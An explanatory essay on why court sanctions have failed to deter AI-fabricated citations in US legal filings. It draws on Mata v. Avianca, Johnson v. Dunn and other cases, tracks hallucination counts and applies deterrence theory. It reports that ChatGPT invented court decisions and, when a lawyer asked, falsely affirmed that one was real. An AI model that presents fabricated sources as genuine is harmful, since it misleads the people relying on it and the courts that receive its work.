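# Why court sanctions have failed to deter AI-fabricated citations by lawyers

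## How invented cases reach the courts, and how courts can punish them

Lawyers now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT to research and draft court filings. These systems sometimes cite decisions that no court ever issued, a result of how developers build and train them. A fabricated citation is a reference in a court filing to a decision, statute or quotation that does not exist. Hallucination is the broader term for any false content that an AI language model presents as fact.

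In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined lawyers over AI-fabricated citations. American courts have since fined dozens more lawyers, removed some from their cases and reported others to disciplinary bodies, but lawyers have kept filing such citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". She cited 239 cases of AI hallucinations in filings by lawyers in the United States, a count from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

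### What a citation is for

American courts treat earlier decisions as a source of law. A higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, and a ruling from elsewhere may still persuade them. So a lawyer who wants a judge to allow a late claim looks for decisions that allowed similar claims and cites them in a written argument called a brief. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) equates fabricating a citation with pointing to made-up law.

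A legal citation identifies a decision and where to find it. In "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)", the parties are Zicherman and Korean Air Lines, and the Supreme Court's 1996 decision begins on page 217 of volume 516 of the United States Reports. Citations to lower-court decisions also name the court in the brackets. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts. Commercial databases such as Westlaw add their own numbers. A careful lawyer also gives the exact page that supports the point.

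Judges usually start their research from the authorities that the two sides supply, and they count on each side to catch the other's mistakes. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, describes one case in which this process nearly failed and another in which it did. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), Judge Michael Wilner found the authorities in a brief persuasive enough to look up, discovered that they did not exist, and admitted that he could have put them into an order. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on nonexistent cases. The appeals court found eleven more hallucinated or irrelevant citations in the appeal brief and fined the lawyer $2,500. Checking a fake brief also takes far more work than producing one, which a federal judge in Mississippi called a "creation-response imbalance." One side can generate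 the brief with a click, but the opponent and the court must then check every name and number in it.

### Four kinds of false citation

The simplest kind of fabrication is an invented case. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a self-represented litigant in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. Sometimes a filing gives the wrong case name for a real citation. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." at a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York. Other filings attribute false quotations to real cases. A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, for a phrase about the courts' power "to police themselves" that does not appear in it.

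A misstated holding is a false account of what a court decided. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh told the Fifth Circuit that the court in an earlier case, *Lewis v. Brown & Root*, had reversed an award of sanctions, when it had affirmed one.

Verification means opening each cited source before filing to confirm that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point. A database search exposes an invented case in a minute or so, but only someone who reads the decision will notice a misstated holding. Elrod observed that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, and that these errors are harder to recognize. A misstated holding is not strictly a fabricated citation, since the decision exists, but courts punish the two together.

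### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case from state to federal court and asked Judge Kevin Castel to dismiss it as filed too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability, gives passengers two years to sue. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

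Steven Schwartz, who had practiced for about thirty years in the New York state courts, wrote the response. He was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Their firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had stopped the two-year clock. Then he typed requests such as "show me more cases", and the program generated summaries of decisions that did not exist. He never had the full text of any. LoDuca checked the style, read none of the cases, and filed the paper on March 1, 2023.

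Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. Castel ran his own search, failed to find several of the decisions, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. LoDuca got extra time by falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached what purported to be eight of the nine decisions, some only in excerpt. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". The supposed decision bore the names of three real appeals judges. It began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion.

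On May 4 the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on May 25 the lawyers admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. They acknowledged that six were invented, though Elrod gives the number as seven and Rodriguez as nine. Schwartz's account kept shifting. He had sworn that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research, then conceded at a June 8 hearing that it was his research. He produced screenshots in which he had asked the program whether *Varghese* was real and it had answered yes. He offered them first as evidence that it had misled him, and later as evidence that he had begun to suspect it. He also testified that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but "just never thought it could be made up."

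Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry and had lied about the vacation, and Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March or April. On June 22 he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as author. He ordered no training, because the firm had already arranged some, and no payment of Avianca's costs, because Avianca had not asked for it. He also did not refer the lawyers for discipline, as the legal news site Above the Law noted, commenting that "it could have been a lot worse". He dismissed Mata's claim as untimely. Rodriguez points out that the lawyers could have made an honest argument, since the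 appeals court above Castel had never decided whether the treaty's time limit could be paused.

The affair reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Castel took the publicity into account, thought the lawyers unlikely to repeat the conduct, and judged $5,000 enough to deter them and others. Liu and colleagues describe a prevailing argument that high-profile sanctions would make filers more careful. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped the idea because it concluded that existing rules would deter misuse. Elrod recounted that decision in 2026 and added that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

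### The courts' powers

Castel acted under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers civil cases in federal trial courts. Anyone who signs or files a court paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a citation that has turned out to be false breaches the rule again. The certification does not expressly mention citations. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's proposal to the rules committee, would add a line certifying that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited", much as the Florida Supreme Court has done for that state's courts.

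A Rule 11 proceeding can start with the opponent or with the judge. An opponent must serve the sanctions motion on the offending lawyer and wait 21 days before filing it. The lawyer can escape the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper in that time, a protection called the "safe harbor". A judge instead issues a show-cause order, which describes the conduct and directs the lawyer to explain why no sanction should follow. The safe harbor doesn't apply to these orders, though appeals courts disagree about how blameworthy the lawyer must be. Rodriguez found that judges have generally started the proceedings in hallucination cases. This affects who gets the money, because Rule 11 provides for a fee award, an order that the offender pay the other side's legal costs, only on an opponent's motion, whereas a fine goes to the court. Judges can also reprimand a lawyer, strike the paper or order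 training, and the law firm normally shares responsibility.

Under Rule 11, a sanction may go no further than is needed to stop the offender from doing it again and to discourage other people in a similar position. Castel followed earlier rulings that a court should choose the least severe sanction that will achieve this. In *Business Guides* (1991), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that the rule exists to deter baseless filings, not to reward the people they harm. Under the original rule of 1938, courts had to find bad faith, and for forty years they rarely punished anyone. An amendment in 1983 substituted an objective test and made sanctions compulsory, which drew complaints that it chilled novel arguments. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave judges back their discretion and added the present limit. In the survey behind the Federal Judicial Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the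 Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, only about one judge in ten rated the compulsory version very effective. The survey didn't measure filings, but it recorded the opinions of the people who applied the rule.

A judge who sets a Rule 11 fine is therefore making a forecast about how other lawyers will react to it.

Apart from Rule 11, every federal court has inherent power to punish abuse of its process, and Castel cited this power as an alternative basis for his order. A separate statute lets courts charge lawyers for the costs of needlessly multiplying proceedings, but he declined to use it because delay was not among the harms. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c) lets appeals courts discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" after notice and a chance to respond.

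*Fletcher* shows how much work can be involved. The appeal concerned sanctions against another lawyer at Hersh's firm. In December 2025 the Fifth Circuit sent Hersh a show-cause order listing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. She answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not believe her and asked further questions. She then admitted to using AI, but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court checked the case summaries on the free legal websites she had named and found none of the quotations. In February 2026 it ordered her to pay $2,500, partly for failing to check the brief and partly for her evasive answers.

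Disciplinary referral puts a lawyer's license at risk, because the court reports the lawyer to a body that can reprimand, suspend or disbar them. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York referred a lawyer to its grievance panel over one invented case and imposed no fine.

### What deterrence means

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, presents deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh what they could gain from an offense against what they could lose. Specific deterrence discourages the punished person from reoffending, while general deterrence discourages everyone else from offending. Castel's $5,000 penalty had to do both, and the rising number of cases is mainly evidence about general deterrence.

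Under the theory, a penalty's effect depends on three properties. Certainty is the likelihood that an offense is punished. A false citation is punished only if someone notices it and a court then acts. Severity is how much the punishment harms the offender. Speed, called "celerity" in the older literature, is how soon the punishment follows the offense. In *Mata*, the fine came nearly four months after the filing.

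Researchers do not give certainty, severity and speed equal weight. NIJ calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin's chapter *Deterrence* likewise finds far more empirical support for certainty than for severity. It considers the effect of speed ambiguous even in theory, except for fines, which are always better paid later. Both sources concern crime rather than professional discipline, and they are not independent, because the NIJ summary draws on an earlier essay by Nagin. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025) argues that behavior depends most on how likely people think punishment is. Tyler adds that deterrence tends to produce small gains in compliance at a high cost.

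All of this presupposes somebody who sees a choice. LoDuca plainly had one when he signed without opening a single case. Schwartz said that he did not know ChatGPT could invent decisions, and if that was true on March 1, the prospect of a fine could hardly have stopped him. (Castel refused to believe that he still thought so in late April.)

There are four possible explanations for why the filings continued after *Mata*. The penalties may be too small, since a few thousand dollars is little compared with the value of the hours that unchecked AI drafting saves. They may be too uncertain and too slow, so that lawyers reasonably expect to go unpunished. The errors may be impossible to deter with penalties, because a lawyer who trusts the citations, or never thinks about them, isn't weighing the costs. Finally, the counts may not show that sanctions failed, since they would rise as AI use spread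 and courts looked more closely, even if sanctions had made many lawyers more careful.

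## What the case counts show, and whether they prove that deterrence failed

In April 2026 National Public Radio (NPR) ran a story about AI errors in court papers, which Michigan Public carried as *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. Charlotin told the reporter that there had recently been "10 cases from 10 different courts on a single day". He had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide, about 800 of them from American courts, and said the rate was still increasing. The reporter noted that a court had fined the lawyers for MyPillow chief executive Mike Lindell $3,000 each, and said this cautionary tale didn't seem to have had much effect.

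Liu and colleagues similarly treat the yearly growth in filings with fabricated citations as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would deter careless filers. They found more than 1,000 such filings by combining Charlotin's list with their own research.

### The count since April

The total has nearly doubled since the NPR story. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier there were 712, according to *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Charlotin was then adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September 2025.

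A running total, however, keeps rising even when new cases become less frequent, as they have during 2026. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. The NPR story appeared just after the busiest quarter of the year so far. That quarter averaged about five cases a day, so a day with ten was unusual even then. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

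Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The November list includes 944 cases from before 2026, but the whole list had only 712 in late December 2025. Courts may have issued a few of the other 232 decisions in the last days of that month, but he must have found most of them later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by about a third, it would exceed the first quarter's current count.

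The count is still rising in Britain. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases. The list had 76 cases on September 3 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 on October 28 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started his list in April 2025, when he was teaching about the limits of language models and realized there was little data on hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is strongest for the United States because American court records are easier to get.

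Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out bare accusations, though he includes some cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use as a judgment call. Each decision counts once, whether it involves one invented case or twenty.

In many of the cases on the list, the judge only issued a warning, although the NPR reporter described it as a tally of courts sanctioning people. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026, and found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer record a professional sanction.

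Some entries involve no false citation. In a Dutch tax appeal from 2024, the taxpayer's side relied on a ChatGPT list of ten cars supposedly comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast, and the court rejected the valuation. In other entries, nobody established that AI was to blame. A Spanish lawyer who cited 19 nonexistent Constitutional Court decisions blamed a database error, and the court reprimanded the lawyer without deciding where the citations came from. Still others involve real authorities that do not support the point for which a party cited them. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that this was true of 933 of the 2,203 cases listed on October 19.

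Charlotin's list probably omits many more cases than the marginal ones it includes. He writes that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider" than his list, which misses fabrications that nobody notices and those that the two sides resolve between themselves. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from the legal software company Clio, gives an anecdote about a lawyer who found hallucinated citations in her opponent's brief and told him privately. He threatened her with sanctions if she was making it up, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations corrected and no acknowledgment. Unless the judge wrote about the brief, Charlotin had no way to find it. The 21-day safe harbor in Rule 11 encourages lawyers to resolve the problem this way.

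Charlotin's list seems fairly reliable for U.S. federal court decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares it with Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of American law, which both flag decisions that discuss unverifiable citations. In early June 2026, Charlotin had about 720 federal decisions, Lexis 673 and Westlaw 645. The counts differed much more for state courts, at about 340, 216 and 152 respectively. This is a serious gap because state courts hear most American lawsuits.

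### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves in court. In October, Vaquill counted 885 of these entries and 587 involving lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* found the same pattern in early March 2026, when the list held 982 cases. American lawyers were solely responsible for 257 of those and self-represented Americans for 412. Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year, but it hardly changed between March and October.

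The labels are imperfect. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, is listed as a self-represented litigant, although Cohen's own lawyer cited the three cases that Google's Bard had invented.

A total that combines lawyers and self-represented litigants is a poor measure of whether sanctions deter lawyers. Self-represented litigants have no law license to lose through a disciplinary referral, and judges have often treated them leniently. Most of the self-represented Americans whom Charlotin lists for mid-2024 received only a warning.

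Vaquill counts 4 American cases involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. These add up to 586, one short of the total, and one row of the download has no date. The figures also fit earlier counts from the same list. The Fifth Circuit's figure of 239 dates from February 18, 2026, and eDiscovery Today counted about 263 about two weeks later, including the few in which a lawyer shared the blame. The low number for 2024 is also plausible, since Charlotin's own page shows only four cases between mid-February and late September of that year.

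Lawyers' cases thus came more than twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025, though they too seem to have slowed during the year. At the start of June, UNC Law Library attributed about 40% of the 1,058 American cases to lawyers, or roughly 420. By that estimate, the list gained about 160 lawyer cases in the three months before June and about 165 in the four months after. The estimate uses a rounded percentage, so the slowdown could be somewhat larger or smaller.

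The jump from 14 to 207 cases is more doubtful than the later growth. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he had to find those from 2023 and 2024 after the fact. From mid-2025 he was finding cases as they came out, while reporters wrote about his list and readers sent him more. Some of the jump is probably due to when he began collecting, though nobody has worked out how much.

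### How the count could rise while lawyers grew more careful

The number of cases could have climbed even if every lawyer who used AI became somewhat more careful after *Mata*, because far more legal work now involves AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 industry report that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools on the job. It also cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% the year before.

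Neither survey figure is specific to court filings. This argument also has a limit, because a group that starts at 80%, like the summer associates, cannot add many more users. But each user can still give AI more work. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, and they found that newer models put more citations into each document.

Court papers provide some direct evidence that AI drafting has spread among self-represented litigants. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for complaints with signs of AI drafting: sentences of unusually even length, a high share of words that AI systems favor, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints scored high on these measures before the public had AI drafting tools, so the study subtracted that baseline. The net increase was 13.9% for complaints written from scratch and 4.3% for those on a standard form. The method can't prove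 that any particular litigant used AI.

Detection probably improved at the same time. When fake citations were a novelty, an opponent who could not find a case might have blamed a typing error and moved on. Lawyers now have a financial reason to check. Bloomberg Government reports that they have learned to ask to be paid for the time they spend contesting an AI-tainted motion, and Clio notes that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court refused to award fees to the side that had failed to catch the other's fabrications. Judges became more alert as well, and in May 2025 the federal court for southern Texas issued a standing order that cautioned everyone against filing unchecked AI output. This evidence suggests that the detection rate rose, but it does not measure the rate.

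Decisions also come months after the filings. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, one of the cases in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, the state's lawyers pointed out fabricated citations in April 2025. The lawyer who had filed them addressed the problem only when the judges questioned him in November, and the court ruled in March 2026. The case is therefore counted in 2026, although he wrote the brief no later than the spring of 2025. Any effect of the heavier penalties of early 2026 would take a while to appear in the tracker, so the rise in the first quarter of 2026 is not evidence that those penalties failed to deter lawyers.

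Clio compares about 955 American cases with known AI fabrications to the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 1, 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Those lawsuits contain some 200 million separate filings. Clio sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in the rate looking low, but it concedes the comparison's two main weaknesses. The 955 leave out undetected fabrications, and the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. Many lawsuits also end without anyone filing a legal argument, so they offered no occasion to cite a fake case.

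A narrower comparison gives a much higher rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, cite a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in the federal courts in 2025. Charlotin's roughly 720 federal decisions amount to about one for every 880 of those cases. The comparison is rough because the decisions span three years and not all of them come from civil cases.

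The recorded cases are rare by either measure. Their rarity suggests that fake citations have not overrun the courts, but it is weak evidence about whether sanctions deter lawyers. That depends on how common the cases would have been if courts had punished no one.

### A worked example

The sceptical arguments fit into one line of arithmetic:

The number of recorded cases equals the number of AI-assisted filings multiplied by the share left unchecked, the chance that an unchecked filing contains a false citation, and the chance that the false citation is detected and leads to a ruling.

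Sanctions are meant to reduce the share left unchecked, which measures carelessness, but the count depends on all four terms. Nobody has good values for these terms, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Year one | Year two, same carelessness | Year two, half the carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Share left unchecked | 20% | 20% | 10% |
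| Chance that an unchecked filing contains a false citation | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Filings with a false citation | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of detection and a ruling | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 320 | 160 |

In the middle column, lawyers are as careless as before, but AI use and detection have each grown fourfold. The count therefore rises sixteenfold, slightly more than the actual rise from 14 to 207. In the last column, lawyers have halved the share of filings they leave unchecked, and the count still rises eightfold. If sanctions caused that improvement, they kept 4,000 bad filings out of court in a single year, even though the number of listed cases rose from 20 to 160.

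An AI system that cites more cases per brief will also produce more briefs with false citations, even if its error rate per citation stays the same. If 2% of its citations are false and the errors are independent, an unchecked brief with ten citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation, and one with twenty has a 33% chance.

The same arithmetic can also support a pessimistic view. If detection stays at 1% and lawyers leave 80% of their 400,000 filings unchecked, the count is again 320. The count alone doesn't show whether lawyers have stayed the same or become four times as careless.

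A falling count, like the one during 2026, is just as ambiguous. Suppose that, starting from the figures in the last column, better tools cut the chance of a false citation from 10% to 5%, but lawyers come to trust these tools and leave 15% of their filings unchecked instead of 10%. The recorded cases would fall from 160 to 120 even though lawyers were checking fewer filings. Detection could also fall if the shift that Elrod noticed from invented cases to subtler errors continues. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the penalties have started to work, and Charlotin does not mainly attribute it to them.

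### What the counts can settle

The counts do refute the prediction that sanctions would end the problem. Castel and the Fifth Circuit had both expected the existing rules and penalties to deter lawyers. In 2025 and 2026, American courts issued 568 decisions involving lawyers and hallucinated material. Better detection may explain why more of these cases were found, but it cannot explain why there were still so many to find two years after *Mata* made the front page.

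The case counts don't show whether there would have been more false citations without sanctions, so they can't support either the claim that sanctions reduced the number or the claim that sanctions achieved nothing. The sceptics have shown that the count could rise even if lawyers became more careful, but not that lawyers did become more careful. Showing that would require figures on how often lawyers check citations, which the surveys of AI use do not provide.

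A lower rate of carelessness may not help the courts much, because their workload depends on the number of bad filings they receive. In the last column of the example, that number doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 even though lawyers become more careful. A judge could reasonably call this a policy failure, even if an economist would call it successful deterrence.

To test whether sanctions deter fabricated citations, researchers could draw a random sample of lawyers' briefs from each year, check every citation, and estimate how many of the briefs were written with AI. They could then see whether the error rate fell faster in courts that had punished lawyers heavily than in courts that had not. Charlotin's list is not enough for that comparison because it contains only the filings that a court caught and wrote about.

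## The view that the penalties have been too small

Judges have had to set penalties without such a study, and some have concluded from the steady flow of cases that the fines were too low. They reason that a lawyer who doesn't check AI-drafted briefs saves time on every brief but is fined only occasionally. If the fine is modest, the lawyer can pay it and still come out ahead.

Rodriguez, who makes the fullest academic case for this view, wants sanctions severe enough to cancel the financial gain from misconduct, but concedes that it is hard to tell an effective fine from an inconsequential one. Judge Anna Manasco of the federal trial court in northern Alabama likewise wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that a sanction must make this misuse of AI "unprofitable for lawyers and litigants".

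### What courts charged until late 2025

In the Rule 11 cases that Rodriguez collected, fines were by far the most common sanction, ranging from $250 to $7,500 per lawyer. Judges compare their fines with earlier ones, so the $5,000 fine in *Mata* stayed near the top of the range for almost two years.

Jukka Ruohonen, an assistant professor at the University of Southern Denmark, examined a wider group of cases in Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). He ran automated text searches on the 719 incidents that Charlotin had listed by mid-December 2025. About 28% had led to warnings, 19% to fines, 2% to dismissal of the case and 2% to no sanction. Most of the 51 American fines were below $5,000, though a few exceeded $20,000. The percentages are rough because the four categories cover only about half the incidents. The list also includes self-represented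 litigants, whom courts treat more leniently, so courts probably treated lawyers somewhat more harshly than the percentages suggest.

Fee awards can be much larger. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025), a Florida federal court ordered a lawyer who had misused AI in four related cases to pay the other side $85,567.75. But Rodriguez found few fee awards.

The fines on Mike Lindell's lawyers were more typical. In *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster filed a brief in Colorado with nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases that do not exist. Kachouroff told Judge Nina Wang that he had written a draft and "then we ran it through AI". He admitted that he had not checked the citations and that he knew Rule 11 still applied. The two lawyers later claimed to have filed an earlier draft by mistake. Wang compared the files and found that the version they had reviewed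 as final contained the same errors, including three invented cases. She fined them $3,000 each, with Kachouroff's firm sharing his fine.

After the trial, Kachouroff filed another faulty brief. It presented a Kansas trial court's decision as a ruling of the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in Colorado, and misdescribed what the Kansas court had decided. The case was real this time, but Wang had already sanctioned him for the same type of error. She wrote that her earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026). Kachouroff said that the only generative AI he had used was Westlaw's, for research, but Wang doubted that the mistake was merely human. In May 2026 she fined him another $5,000, according to Reason's *$5K Sanctions for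 Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*. She decided against a disciplinary referral because he had told her that he was giving up trial work for health reasons.

In a similar case in Pennsylvania federal court, Raja Rajan filed more fake citations after being fined $2,500 for earlier ones. He asked for a $950 penalty because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions, but the judge imposed $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026).

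The cases of both repeat offenders support the view that a penalty of a few thousand dollars is too small, at least for some lawyers. Rajan's case may also count against that view, because if he paid much of the $73,500 before the second filing, a far larger sum had failed to make him careful. Two cases are also little evidence of how most lawyers behave after a fine.

### HoosierVac

Some judges have tried to increase the fines. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, a federal case in Indiana, Rafael Ramirez filed three briefs that each cited a decision that does not exist. At a hearing in January 2025, he said that he had used AI before, for tasks such as drafting agreements, and did not know that it could invent cases. Magistrate Judge Mark Dinsmore recommended a fine of $15,000, or $5,000 for each brief. He listed earlier fines of $2,000 to $5,000,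 including the one in *Mata*, and wrote that they had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent".

In May 2025 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana made the final decision and fined Ramirez $6,000. The judge repeated Dinsmore's remark that earlier fines had failed, but the new fine came to $2,000 per brief, the bottom of the range Dinsmore had listed. Ramirez had argued that a fine had become pointless because his reputation had already suffered "significant and irreversible harm". The judge disagreed, but counted that harm in his favor, along with the training he had taken and his referral to Indiana's disciplinary commission.

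The other side had asked that Ramirez pay for its extra legal work. Dinsmore could not order this, because he had started the sanctions proceeding himself. Rodriguez proposes amending the rule so that judges can award fees on their own initiative, which would raise the usual penalty without requiring larger fines.

### Johnson v. Dunn

Two months after the HoosierVac fine, Manasco decided that no fine would be enough. Frankie Johnson, an Alabama prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending Dunn at public expense. In May 2025 they filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and produce documents. The motions contained five false citations.

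| Citation | What the lawyers cited it for | What Manasco and Johnson's lawyers found |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Baker* (2013) | Broad rights to obtain evidence | A real *Baker* case, at a different page, about a criminal sentence |
| *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* (2021) | A refusal to delay a deposition | Only a 1939 state decision about a traffic offense |
| *Greer v. Warden* (2020) | A refusal to grant a prisoner's request for delay | No such case |
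| *Wilson v. Jackson* (2006) | Permission to question a prisoner | No such case, and a Westlaw number belonging to a maritime injury case |
| *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.* (2006) | The uselessness of general objections | A real case of that name, but no decision making that point |

Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results to the motions without checking them. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, corrected the grammar and filed them. He did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not review one motion and approved the other after a brief scan. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT.

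In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wrong. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restriction and had not followed it. Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably and released it without sanction.

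The judge could not use Rule 11, which exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Instead she relied on the court's inherent power, which required her to find that each lawyer's conduct was at least equivalent to bad faith. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings, and the other two had put their names to the motions without trying to verify the citations.

Manasco reviewed the earlier cases, in which most fines ran from $500 to $5,000. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also thought a fine did not reflect how serious it is to make up law. In her view, such penalties have little effect when the client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway. The Alabama attorney general's office had told her that Lunsford remained its counsel of choice.

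Butler Snow asked for a modest sanction on the firm, pointing to the bad publicity and to real cases that supported the same legal points. Manasco rejected both arguments. She called the existence of the real cases "a stroke of pure luck" and reasoned that leniency because of them would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of the law to use AI without checking. She also did not think bad publicity should take the place of professional discipline by the courts.

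She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and any other body that had licensed them. She gave them ten days to send her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in each of their pending cases. She also had the order published in the Federal Supplement, the printed series of federal trial court decisions. She did not suspend them from practice in her district, partly because 28 lawyers from another firm had checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

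Manasco's sanctions threatened the lawyers' work and their standing with clients and other judges, which a $5,000 fine would hardly have affected. Her evidence that fines had failed was weaker, because it was mainly a count of cases. She also wrote that the three lawyers "must have known" they would be deeply embarrassed and might face harsh consequences. She took this as a reason for a heavier sanction, but it also gives reason to doubt that they were thinking about consequences when they filed the motions.

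### When a fine makes checking worthwhile

Some simple arithmetic shows how large a fine would have to be for a lawyer who cares only about money. Such a lawyer checks a brief when

chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of checking.

If a brief has 20 citations, each takes six minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking costs $600. The break-even chance of being penalized is $600 divided by the penalty, and above that chance, checking is cheaper.

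| Penalty | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60% |
| $2,500 (Rajan's first fine) | 24% |
| $5,000 (*Mata*) | 12% |
| $15,000 (Dinsmore's recommendation) | 4% |
| $85,568 (*ByoPlanet*) | 0.7% |
| $109,700 (a later order in Oregon) | 0.55% |

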